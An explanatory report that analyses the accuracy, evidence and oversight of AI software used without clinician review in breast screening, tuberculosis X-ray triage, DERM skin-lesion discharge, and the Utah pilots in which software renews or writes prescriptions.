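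The difference could be due to chance, since the results are consistent with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with software. The upper end of that range is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had agreed to tolerate. Sensitivity, which here counts interval cancers as missed, was 80.5% with software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same.

These are the best results so far for software in breast screening, but they do not show that mammograms can safely go unread, because a radiologist read every one in MASAI. A comparable test of Vara's certified use would need a similar number of women and a similar follow-up period. Even then, the interval cancer rate would not include some errors. If the software closes a mammogram that shows cancer, and the cancer causes no symptoms before a radiologist finds it at the next screening, it counts as a success for that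 round, although the woman's treatment has been delayed by up to two years.

### A programme of 100,000 women

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, and two radiologists reading each mammogram would detect cancer in 600 of the women. If the software closes half of the cases, it saves 100,000 readings but misses any of the 600 cancers that are in that half.

Another simulation, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study of 99,489 participants in BreastScreen Norway*, found that closing 55% of cases would have missed 15 of 688 cancers. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) simulated closing about half of cases in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams?* and found that this would miss 7% of the cancers that radiologists had caught.

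| Source of the error rate | Share of the 600 cancers missed | Cancers missed | Error rate among 50,000 closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 1.6% | 9 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Norway | 2.2% | 13 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues | 7% | 42 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Malmö | 10.3% | 62 | 1 in 800 |
| Closing cases at random | 50% | 300 | 1 in 170 |

The studies closed between 47% and 57% of cases, so the counts are approximate. The Malmö figure is especially uncertain, with a confidence interval corresponding to 19 to 105 missed cancers. Negative predictive value is again a poor guide, because even closing cases at random would give a value of 99.4%.

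At PRAIM's rates, the programme would miss nine cancers and spare about 580 women a false alarm. It would also save about 1,100 hours of reading, since radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram labelled normal. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each one without the label, so closing half of the cases would save less than half of the reading time.

The programme might never notice the nine missed cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reported that 27% of cancers were interval cancers under ordinary double reading in southern Denmark. At that rate, a programme that detects 600 cancers at screening would expect about 230 more before the next round, and that number would typically vary by about 15 in either direction by chance. Nine more cancers would be within that variation, although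 an increase of 62 would probably stand out.

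## Tuberculosis X-rays and suspected skin cancer

Many clinics that test for tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs, have nobody trained to read a chest X-ray, whereas European breast screening programmes have radiologists who could read the mammograms that software reports on alone. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" of chest X-rays taken to look for tuberculosis. In England, which is short of dermatologists, some hospitals let a program called DERM discharge patients whom family doctors have referred with suspected skin cancer.

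### WHO's recommendation

The recommendation applies to people aged 15 and over in groups WHO recommends screening, such as prisoners, people with HIV and people who have been in contact with a tuberculosis patient. It covers screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and triage, which decides who needs further tests.

WHO rated the evidence as low certainty and made the recommendation conditional, so a country can reasonably decide against it. WHO (2025) kept the same wording in its guidelines on tuberculosis and other illnesses. There is less evidence for screening than for triage. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) noted that there were still few data on using the software to search whole communities, where most undiagnosed people are.

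### From X-ray to sputum test

1. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray.
2. The software gives the image a score for how strongly it suggests tuberculosis. The score is not the probability that the person has the disease, and a score of 50 from one product does not mean the same as 50 from another.
3. The programme compares the score with a threshold that it has chosen.
4. A person who scores above the threshold gives a sample of sputum (phlegm from the lungs) for a rapid molecular test, which looks for the bacterium's DNA. Health Policy Watch notes that this test has to confirm the disease.
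5. A person who scores below the threshold usually goes home without a sputum test. If nobody reads the X-ray, this is a closed case, and software built only to find tuberculosis will not mention a lung tumour or an enlarged heart.

*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin et al., 2021) compared five AI products on X-rays from about 24,000 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using a molecular sputum test as the reference standard. All five outperformed the local radiologists. Only two, qXR and CAD4TB, met WHO's minimum target for a triage test, a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 70%. But any of the five could have halved the number of sputum tests while finding at least 90% of the people with tuberculosis.

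The review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* describes two other evaluations. One tested qXR and CAD4TB on 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi, Pakistan, almost all of them HIV-negative. The other tested a later version of CAD4TB on 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, 48% of whom had HIV. The table applies their results to 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom have tuberculosis.

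| | qXR, Karachi | CAD4TB, Karachi | CAD4TB, Lesotho and South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Specificity | 75% | 69% | 68% |
| Sputum tests needed | 318 | 372 | 376 |
| False alarms among those tested | 225 | 279 | 286 |
| People with tuberculosis sent home | 7 | 7 | 10 |

The review counts both Karachi results as meeting WHO's target, although CAD4TB's specificity was just below 70%. The difference between Karachi and southern Africa could come from HIV, the version of the software or the mix of patients.

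### Why programmes set their own threshold

The same threshold gives different results in different groups because the software scores what the lungs look like, and other things besides tuberculosis affect that:

- **Past tuberculosis** leaves scars that remain after a cure. The software may give a scarred lung a high score, which causes more false alarms.
- **Older people** have more lung disease of other kinds, with the same effect. In Dhaka, all five products did worse in older people and in people who had had tuberculosis before.
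- **HIV** can weaken the immune response that produces the typical damage, so an infected lung may look almost normal and score below the threshold.
- **The site** matters because people who come to a clinic with symptoms tend to have more advanced disease than people found in a door-to-door search. X-ray machines also differ.

A programme could set a separate threshold for each group. Raising it for people with scarred lungs would avoid many false alarms, but these people are also more likely than others to get tuberculosis again.

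The threshold also depends on how many sputum tests a programme can afford. With qXR's accuracy in Karachi, a clinic where 10% of patients have tuberculosis would do about three sputum tests for each case it found. Screening a community where 1% of people have it would require about 28 tests per case found. A programme with few test cartridges may therefore accept a higher threshold and more missed cases.

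WHO's 2021 guideline includes a section on calibrating the software before routine use. One way to calibrate it is to give everyone in a local sample both an X-ray and a sputum test, then see how many cases each threshold would have missed. Where the disease is rare, the sample must be large. If 1% of people have it, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten cases, and missing one more lowers the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

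Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues tested Google's software in 1,978 adults from a population with high rates of tuberculosis and HIV (*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, 2024). They used two thresholds. One favoured sensitivity, and the other was meant to match how radiologists read X-rays.

### What the sputum test can correct

The sputum test removes most of the harm from false alarms. In the table, qXR would wrongly flag 225 people. If the sputum test gave a false positive in 1% of people without the disease, about two of those 225 would be treated unnecessarily. The others would lose some time and perhaps worry for a day or two.

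The test cannot help the seven people with tuberculosis whom the software sends home, because they never take the test. It also misses some of the cases sent to it. If it detects 85% of them, the programme finds 79 of the 100 people with tuberculosis instead of 93. People who go home with the disease get sicker and may infect others.

For people with HIV, WHO strongly recommends also asking about cough, fever, weight loss and night sweats, and evaluating anyone who has even one of these symptoms. A person with symptoms can then get a sputum test despite a low score.

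### How DERM reads a skin lesion

British dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, and about 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use. Only 6% of the urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. A 2021 report counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the NHS in England and 159 full-time vacancies.

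DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts these urgent referrals. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the mole or patch of skin using a smartphone with a dermoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. DERM then assigns the lesion to one of seven categories: three cancers, two precancerous conditions, atypical moles, and benign lesions.

Melanoma causes most skin cancer deaths, squamous cell carcinoma can spread, and basal cell carcinoma grows slowly and rarely spreads. DERM reports the most serious category whose threshold the image crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probable seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, which DERM would report as melanoma if its image also crossed the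 melanoma threshold. The thresholds were set to achieve a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma and precancers.

If DERM classes all of a patient's lesions as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the pictures. A dermatologist reviews everyone else's pictures remotely and decides what to do next.

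About a quarter of patients cannot use the software. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 3,575 of the 14,500 patients went straight to a dermatologist. Their *Response* to critics (2024) lists the most common reasons as lesions too large for the lens, open sores, and hair, tattoos or scars in the way.

### The certificate and NICE's conditions

DERM received a CE Class III certificate in February 2025. Class III is the highest risk class in EU device law, one above the class of ChestLink and Vara's mammogram software. The certificate allows DERM to be used without a clinician's review, according to Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*.

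NICE was slower to accept it. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use it for three years while the company collects evidence, on these conditions:

- A healthcare professional must also review the lesions of people with black or brown skin.
- Someone must regularly monitor DERM's performance.
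- Hospitals should add other protections when necessary, such as a professional's review of further cases or a national framework for local oversight.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that patients must give informed consent. It also suggests that each hospital start by having a dermatologist check DERM's discharges (a "second read") and stop once staff are confident in the process.

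Organisations interpret these conditions differently. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the measures to reduce risk as guidance that hospitals can consider locally. The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* reports that the British Association of Dermatologists wants a dermatologist involved in every case until there is more evidence.

### What DERM missed after deployment

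Thomas and colleagues studied DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. At that time, a dermatologist working with the company still checked every proposed discharge. If the dermatologist disagreed, the patient went to a hospital dermatologist.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 | 734 |
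| Cancers found among the overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

At least 1 in 130 patients proposed for discharge with the earlier version had cancer. With the later version, the second reader sent 734 more patients to hospital dermatologists, and none of them had cancer. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second read.

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disputed this in a commentary. After the switch to the later software version, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell by about half in Birmingham and by almost 40% in West Suffolk. The switch could not have changed how many patients had cancer, so many cancers were probably still undiagnosed when the study ended. Thomas and colleagues agreed that biopsy results were still pending and that more missed cancers might emerge, but pointed out that sensitivity was also high in the earlier period. The reported zero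 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although this does not show that the software performed badly.

Comparisons with dermatologists are also inconclusive. NICE cites one study in which DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs detected 97.0%. In another, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients detected 93.8%. However, DERM correctly cleared only 45% of the lesions that were not cancer, while the dermatologists cleared 77%. Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to dermatologists, but Skin Analytics advertises DERM as "independently proven" to match a face-to-face assessment.

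The largest set of figures comes from the company. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues analysed lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025, of which 90,236 had a confirmed outcome. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion. The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. About 11% of the lesions were cancers, so clearing lesions at random would have given a negative predictive value of about 89% for all skin cancers.

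England had more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of such cases. By the company's figures, 0.5% of discharged cases would be skin cancers, including 0.1% that would be melanomas. Used nationally, DERM would therefore discharge roughly 1,000 people with skin cancer a year, about 200 of them with melanoma. Dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too, so the increase in missed cancers would be smaller.

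The true number could be higher. When a lesion was judged benign without a biopsy, the reference standard was a dermatologist's opinion, so cancers that both DERM and the dermatologist missed were not counted. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, an independent assessment published in 2026, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues estimated from trial data that DERM would discharge about half of patients and that about 1% of all patients would be discharged with a cancer, mostly basal cell carcinoma. That would be about 1 in 50 of those discharged.

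Results from using software without a second read are only beginning to appear. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients at two hospitals that used Class III software, presumably DERM, to discharge people without a clinician's review. The software discharged 31% of patients at one hospital and 25% at the other. The article calls missed cancers "rare" but gives no number. The hospitals saved an estimated 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing patients in person. Part of that saving probably came from dermatologists working remotely, since they discharged another quarter of the patients from photographs.

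In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using DERM in the autumn.

### Darker skin and NICE's other questions

There is too little evidence to show whether DERM is safe for people with darker skin. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, only 94 of the 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis came from people recorded as having one of the two darkest skin types. One was a skin cancer and two were precancers, and DERM referred all three. It also referred 49 of the 88 benign lesions (56%). The company later gave NICE more data, in which DERM missed no cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE still considered the numbers too small.

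Skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin, so evidence about DERM's accuracy for them accumulates slowly. Their melanomas are more often on the palms or soles or under the nails, where DERM cannot be used. Those patients go straight to a dermatologist, which protects them from the software's mistakes but leaves the cancers that matter most to people with dark skin out of its accuracy figures.

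NICE also wants to know whether DERM saves work compared with dermatologists reading photographs without it. A patient discharged from the urgent pathway may still have a painful skin condition that needs treatment, which a dermatologist might have diagnosed at the same appointment. If many of these patients join the ordinary waiting list, the hospital has moved the work rather than reduced it. In March 2026, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) kept this question and accuracy in darker skin as essential evidence, but no longer included a direct comparison of accuracy with dermatologists in that category.

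### A second test and a letter of advice

When DERM flags a lesion, a dermatologist looks at the pictures and can order a biopsy, which settles whether the lesion is cancer. Like the sputum test, this follow-up can catch false alarms, but both checks protect only people with a positive result.

DERM relies on advice to patients as the safeguard for cancers it misses. NHS England says discharged patients receive their results with instructions to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes or worries them. This can work for a melanoma that visibly grows on an arm, but it is less reliable for one on the back of someone who lives alone. Patients may also wait longer to return if the hospital has just told them a mole is benign. There is usually time for a second visit with a basal cell carcinoma, but a delay with melanoma can be fatal.

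Hospitals can check whether the advice works by looking for patients who return with cancer in the same lesion. Thomas and colleagues found none among the patients discharged during their study, but a dermatologist had reviewed all of those discharges, and some patients were discharged only shortly before the study ended. The count may also have missed patients who went to another hospital.

The advice may matter more as the software moves out of hospitals. In June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a Class III version that needs only an ordinary smartphone and that pharmacies could use. The results from NHS hospitals do not establish DERM Zero's accuracy, because they come from lesions that a family doctor had already found suspicious and that were photographed through a magnifying lens.

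## Systems that diagnose and prescribe without a doctor

DERM can discharge a patient but cannot prescribe treatment. In Utah, two companies are testing software that interviews patients, decides what they need and writes prescriptions. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician originally wrote, while Nolla Health's writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

A program that reads X-rays starts with an image, but a prescribing program has to collect most of its evidence by asking the patient questions. Even if its reasoning is sound, it can reach the wrong decision because it never asked about a symptom or the patient answered incorrectly.

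A prescription renewal that no clinician checks is an autonomous result, much like a closed case. The software finds no change that needs a doctor's attention, and the patient gets up to 90 more days of medicine. When the software refers a case instead, a physician reviews it.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company during a trial. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, state licensing officials will not penalise Doctronic for renewing prescriptions, nor the clinician named on each renewal, even if that clinician has no contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but courts have not settled whether the company would be responsible for a mistake, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

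The trial is open to Utah residents who already have a prescription for one of about 190 common drugs. The list includes antidepressants, contraceptives, blood pressure tablets and two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids. The software cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes these steps:

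1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
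4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal is appropriate, it sends one to the pharmacy. If the answers conflict, or the case is complicated or raises a safety concern, it refers the patient to a physician.

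Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal carries a label saying it came from AI, and pharmacists can send it to a Doctronic physician. But the agreement does not give pharmacists the patient's answers to check.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the trial. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and they asked the state to suspend the trial (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused but removed some drugs from the list. HealthDay reports that two were removed, while *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, The Insider's Russian summary of an Associated Press report, says several were, including one for irregular heart rhythms.

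Legion Health has a narrower agreement with Utah to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The drugs it covers include common antidepressants but not lithium, antipsychotics or any drug that needs new blood tests or an ECG to be renewed safely, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### How Nolla prescribes for acne

Nolla began treating patients in Utah on 5 October 2026. Its trial lasts one year and may be extended by two more, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The trial accepts adults with mild to moderate acne, and the software can choose from only eight drugs, all applied to the skin. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the reasons for exclusion.

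The patient pays about $5 a month, scans their face with the app and spends 10 to 15 minutes answering medical questions. The software grades the severity of the acne, chooses a drug based on that grade and the patient's answers, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. As with Doctronic, the prescription carries the name of a clinician who did not write it.

The software refers the patient to a clinician if it cannot identify the skin condition with confidence or if the patient needs a drug that isn't on the list. Patients also check in every week, and those who do not improve move to a clinician's care, Nolla's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

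Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The company must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

### How physician review thins out

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician checks before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
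| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Published accounts disagree about the schedule for physicians to check Doctronic's prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, not the first 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that they would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. The signed agreement contains neither rule, but the state can amend it.

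The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Physicians might never see a renewal of a rarely used drug before the first phase ends. Even if they found no dangerous error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 1 in 84. The equivalent figure for Nolla's first 100 patients is 3%, although a mistake with an acne cream is usually much less dangerous than one with a blood thinner.

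Monthly samples would also be slow to reveal a rare problem. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and 1 in 500 was dangerous, a 5% sample would include a dangerous one about once every ten months.

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after the trial began, so a physician had to approve every renewal.

### What the agreement rates measure

After five months, Doctronic's software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% too cautious. These are the company's figures, and the reviewers were its own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests, on the assumption that a physician who called a referral too cautious would have renewed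 the prescription.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software refers to a physician | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 91% comes from the first row (655 of 720). The second column is a better guide to safety. Of the 258 requests that physicians would not have renewed yet, the software referred 193, or 75%. It would have renewed the other 65, even though the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

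A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and accepted most of them. After that review, at least one physician had accepted 97% of the 720 renewals, and neither had accepted the remaining 22 or so. By that count, the software referred 90% of the requests that needed a physician. But the second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had accepted.

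High agreement is also easier to reach when most requests are straightforward. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the first physician 74% of the time.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more requests. Some of the 87 cautious referrals would then become renewals, but so might some of the 193 that physicians thought were justified, and the published figures would no longer describe the software. The state's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce the software's caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

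In its application to the state, Doctronic relied on an earlier company study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. So the plans matched in nearly all of the 95 or so cases where the diagnoses differed. That may be because different minor illnesses often need the same treatment, or because the study's standard for a match was too loose. The study did not test whether the software could judge if a patient should continue a long-term drug.

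Nolla's agreement rates are also company figures. Nolla says its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Digital Trends reports a claim that clinicians approve more than 97% of its prescriptions and make minor adjustments to the rest. Doctors and software should agree often when there are only eight drugs to choose from and no severe cases. Nolla does not appear to have published results from its Utah patients.

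### When the patient's account is wrong

Suppose a woman who takes apixaban also buys ibuprofen for a sore knee. She doesn't think of it as a medicine, so she leaves it out when the software asks what else she takes. A prescription database would not normally list ibuprofen bought over the counter. Taking both drugs raises her risk of serious bleeding. The software and a physician who reads the same answers both wrongly approve the renewal, and the study records this as agreement.

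IDx-DR's measured sensitivity was about ten percentage points higher when the experts saw only the software's photographs than when they had better images. Doctronic's review resembles the easier test, because the physicians judged each renewal from information the software had gathered.

Some facts are not in the patient's account. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient requesting a refill of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's software cannot. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can also be a chance to notice that a disease is getting worse. Nolla's face scan provides evidence of acne independent of the patient's account, but it cannot show whether the patient is pregnant.

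It is fairer to compare Doctronic's interview with an ordinary prescription renewal than with a full examination. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, its interview might catch problems that a busy clinic would miss. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered requiring access to the patient's health record, and weighed the benefits against the limited information that clinicians often have when they renew a prescription.

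Agreement rates cannot show which method is safer. Researchers would need to compare the software's interviews with full medical records and fresh measurements, then follow patients who used the software and patients with ordinary renewals to see how many in each group were harmed.

The state's early safety report is only modestly reassuring. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the disagreements between its software and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But physicians were still authorising every prescription. Doctronic also has to report only the harm it learns about, and a hospital that treats a patient for bleeding may never tell the company.

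Patients can also lie to get a drug. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the state said fixed blocks prevent it from dispensing controlled substances.

### UpDoc adjusts doses within a physician's limits

UpDoc's software leaves more of the decision with a physician. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared the software, and described it as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). In the company's example, the blood glucose of a patient with type 2 diabetes has drifted out of range. Without requiring an appointment, the software detects the trend, adjusts the insulin dose within limits that a physician has approved, arranges a follow-up test and records the change in the patient's health record.

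In this example, the patient already has a diagnosis, a treatment and a doctor. The software also works from glucose measurements and the health record, so it relies less on what the patient remembers. The limits restrict how far a wrong adjustment can go, but an insulin dose within them could still cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose in someone who has stopped eating because of illness.

UpDoc says Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health are among its first users. In its announcement, the company gives no error rates and does not say whether a clinician checks each dose change before it takes effect.

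### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The FDA has also started its own pilot, TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer digital health devices before the agency has authorised them. The pilot is not limited to generative AI, and it is tied to a Medicare programme for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, long-term pain and depression. The devices must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, so software that treats patients entirely on its own does not qualify.

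FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* explains what companies should provide. The first application needs no evidence of safety, only a description of the device and its purpose and a request for exemption from certain rules. The FDA then asks the companies it is considering for more information, which may include:

- data showing that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably be expected to help patients
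- a plan for reducing risks and monitoring performance
- proposed goals for patients' results and a plan for analysing them

The pilot sets no minimum accuracy, whereas IDx had to agree on targets with the FDA and test its software against them before it could sell IDx-DR.

Once patients are using a device, the company collects data on how it performs and reports adverse events and new risks to the FDA, for example every six months. The FDA expects the company to use the data to apply for ordinary authorisation later. Such data can show whether patients improve, but without a comparison group they cannot show that the device was the reason, because conditions such as depression often improve with time.

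The agency announced the first participant, the glucose-monitoring company Dexcom, in July 2026. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports four participants by 21 August. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Another, Cadence, helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. Care providers must tell patients that a device is part of the pilot and obtain their consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

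The FDA is separately considering rules for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that ranks software partly by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper does not change any rules. On its scale, Doctronic's software would move from supervised to autonomous action once physicians stopped approving each renewal in advance.

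## Access to testing or expert accuracy as the standard

How good Doctronic's interview looks depends on what it is compared with, as with any software that replaces a human reader. One standard requires the software to be as accurate as a specialist. The other requires only that it find more disease in the population than current care does, even if a specialist would do better with any one patient.

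The first standard suits European breast screening, which has radiologists, and the second suits tuberculosis screening, which often doesn't.

Diabetic eye screening in the United States falls between the two, since the country has eye specialists but many people with diabetes don't see them. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded IDx, argues for the second standard. Even accurate specialists can't find disease in people they don't examine. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which he co-wrote, cites an analysis of insurance claims in which only 15.3% of people with diabetes had regular eye examinations.

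### How much disease a programme finds

Abràmoff's measure, "population achieved sensitivity", is in its simple form:

share of disease found = share of people tested × share with gradable images × sensitivity

Suppose 1,000 people have diabetes and 200 of them have more than mild retinopathy. Specialists examine 30% of the 1,000, always get a clear view and detect 95% of the cases among them. A machine tests 80% of the 1,000, gives a result for 96% of those and detects 87% of the cases among people who get a result, which is close to IDx-DR's accuracy in its main trial. The last two columns show the results if 90% of people attend each kind of test.

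| | Specialist, 30% tested | Machine, 80% tested | Specialist, 90% tested | Machine, 90% tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 300 | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| People with a result | 300 | 768 | 900 | 864 |
| People with disease found | 57 | 134 | 171 | 150 |
| Share of all disease found | 28.5% | 66.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% |

The machine finds more than twice as much disease in the first comparison and less in the second. Even if it tested everyone, it would find only 83.5% of the disease. So once specialists examine more than about 88% of people, the machine cannot find as much disease as they do. Below that level, it has to test about 14% more people than the specialists do to find the same amount.

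The simple formula assumes that disease is equally common among people who have the test and people who don't. The full version allows for a difference:

share found = (s × d × c × p₁) / (c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂)

Here s is sensitivity, d is the share with gradable images, c is the share tested, and p₁ and p₂ are the rates of disease among the tested and the untested. If 20% of the people specialists examine have the disease but 30% of the others do, specialists find 21% of all disease instead of 28.5%. Abràmoff and his co-authors think disease is probably more common among people without access, which would strengthen the case for reaching them.

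Neither version counts false alarms, so a programme also needs a minimum specificity.

### Judging software by outcomes instead of a clinician's opinion

Abràmoff also wants developers to test software against the best available evidence of disease, not against an individual clinician's judgment. If the clinician overlooks real damage and the software finds it, a study that assumes the clinician is right will count the software's correct answer as a false alarm.

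He and his co-authors rank reference standards by level. A Level I standard has a known link to patient outcomes. A Level II standard comes from a validated reading centre but has no established link to outcomes, and a Level III standard comes from several clinical experts outside such a centre. A single specialist's reading ranks below all three.

As with IDx-DR, the measured sensitivity of the handheld system, LumineticsGo, depended heavily on which images the experts graded. Its sensitivity was 97.3% per eye when the Wisconsin readers graded the same handheld photographs as the software, but 79.6% when they graded wide-field photographs and OCT scans of the same eyes.

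Even Level I measures outcomes only indirectly, because the researchers did not follow patients to see who lost vision. They relied on older studies in which 18.5% of untreated people at ETDRS level 35 or above developed proliferative retinopathy within three years, compared with at most 1.8% of people at level 20 or below.

The paper assigns these risks to the software's positive and negative results, which overstates how well those results predict risk. About 29% of the positive results and 12% of the negative results were wrong. If missed cases progress as fast as the others, the three-year risk is nearer 14% after a positive result and 4% after a negative one.

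### Do ophthalmologists find only a third of cases?

In the paper on IDx-DR's main trial, Abràmoff and colleagues write that ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had a sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same ETDRS standard. The figures come from three studies designed to evaluate cameras or imaging systems, by Pugh (1993), Lin and colleagues (2002) and Lawrence (2004). Lawrence also used the clinical examination as a second reference standard.

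IDx-DR's 87% looks much better, and Chief Healthcare Executive repeated the comparison when the trial's results came out. In 2024, the paper on the handheld system put ophthalmologists at "around 30–40%". It cited two studies as the only ones available and left out the 73%.

The comparison isn't fair, because these ophthalmologists did not examine the patients in IDx's trial. Sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is. IDx-DR mostly missed early cases, so its sensitivity would also be lower in a group with more early cases. The studies are also old, and an ophthalmologist today can add an OCT scan to the examination.

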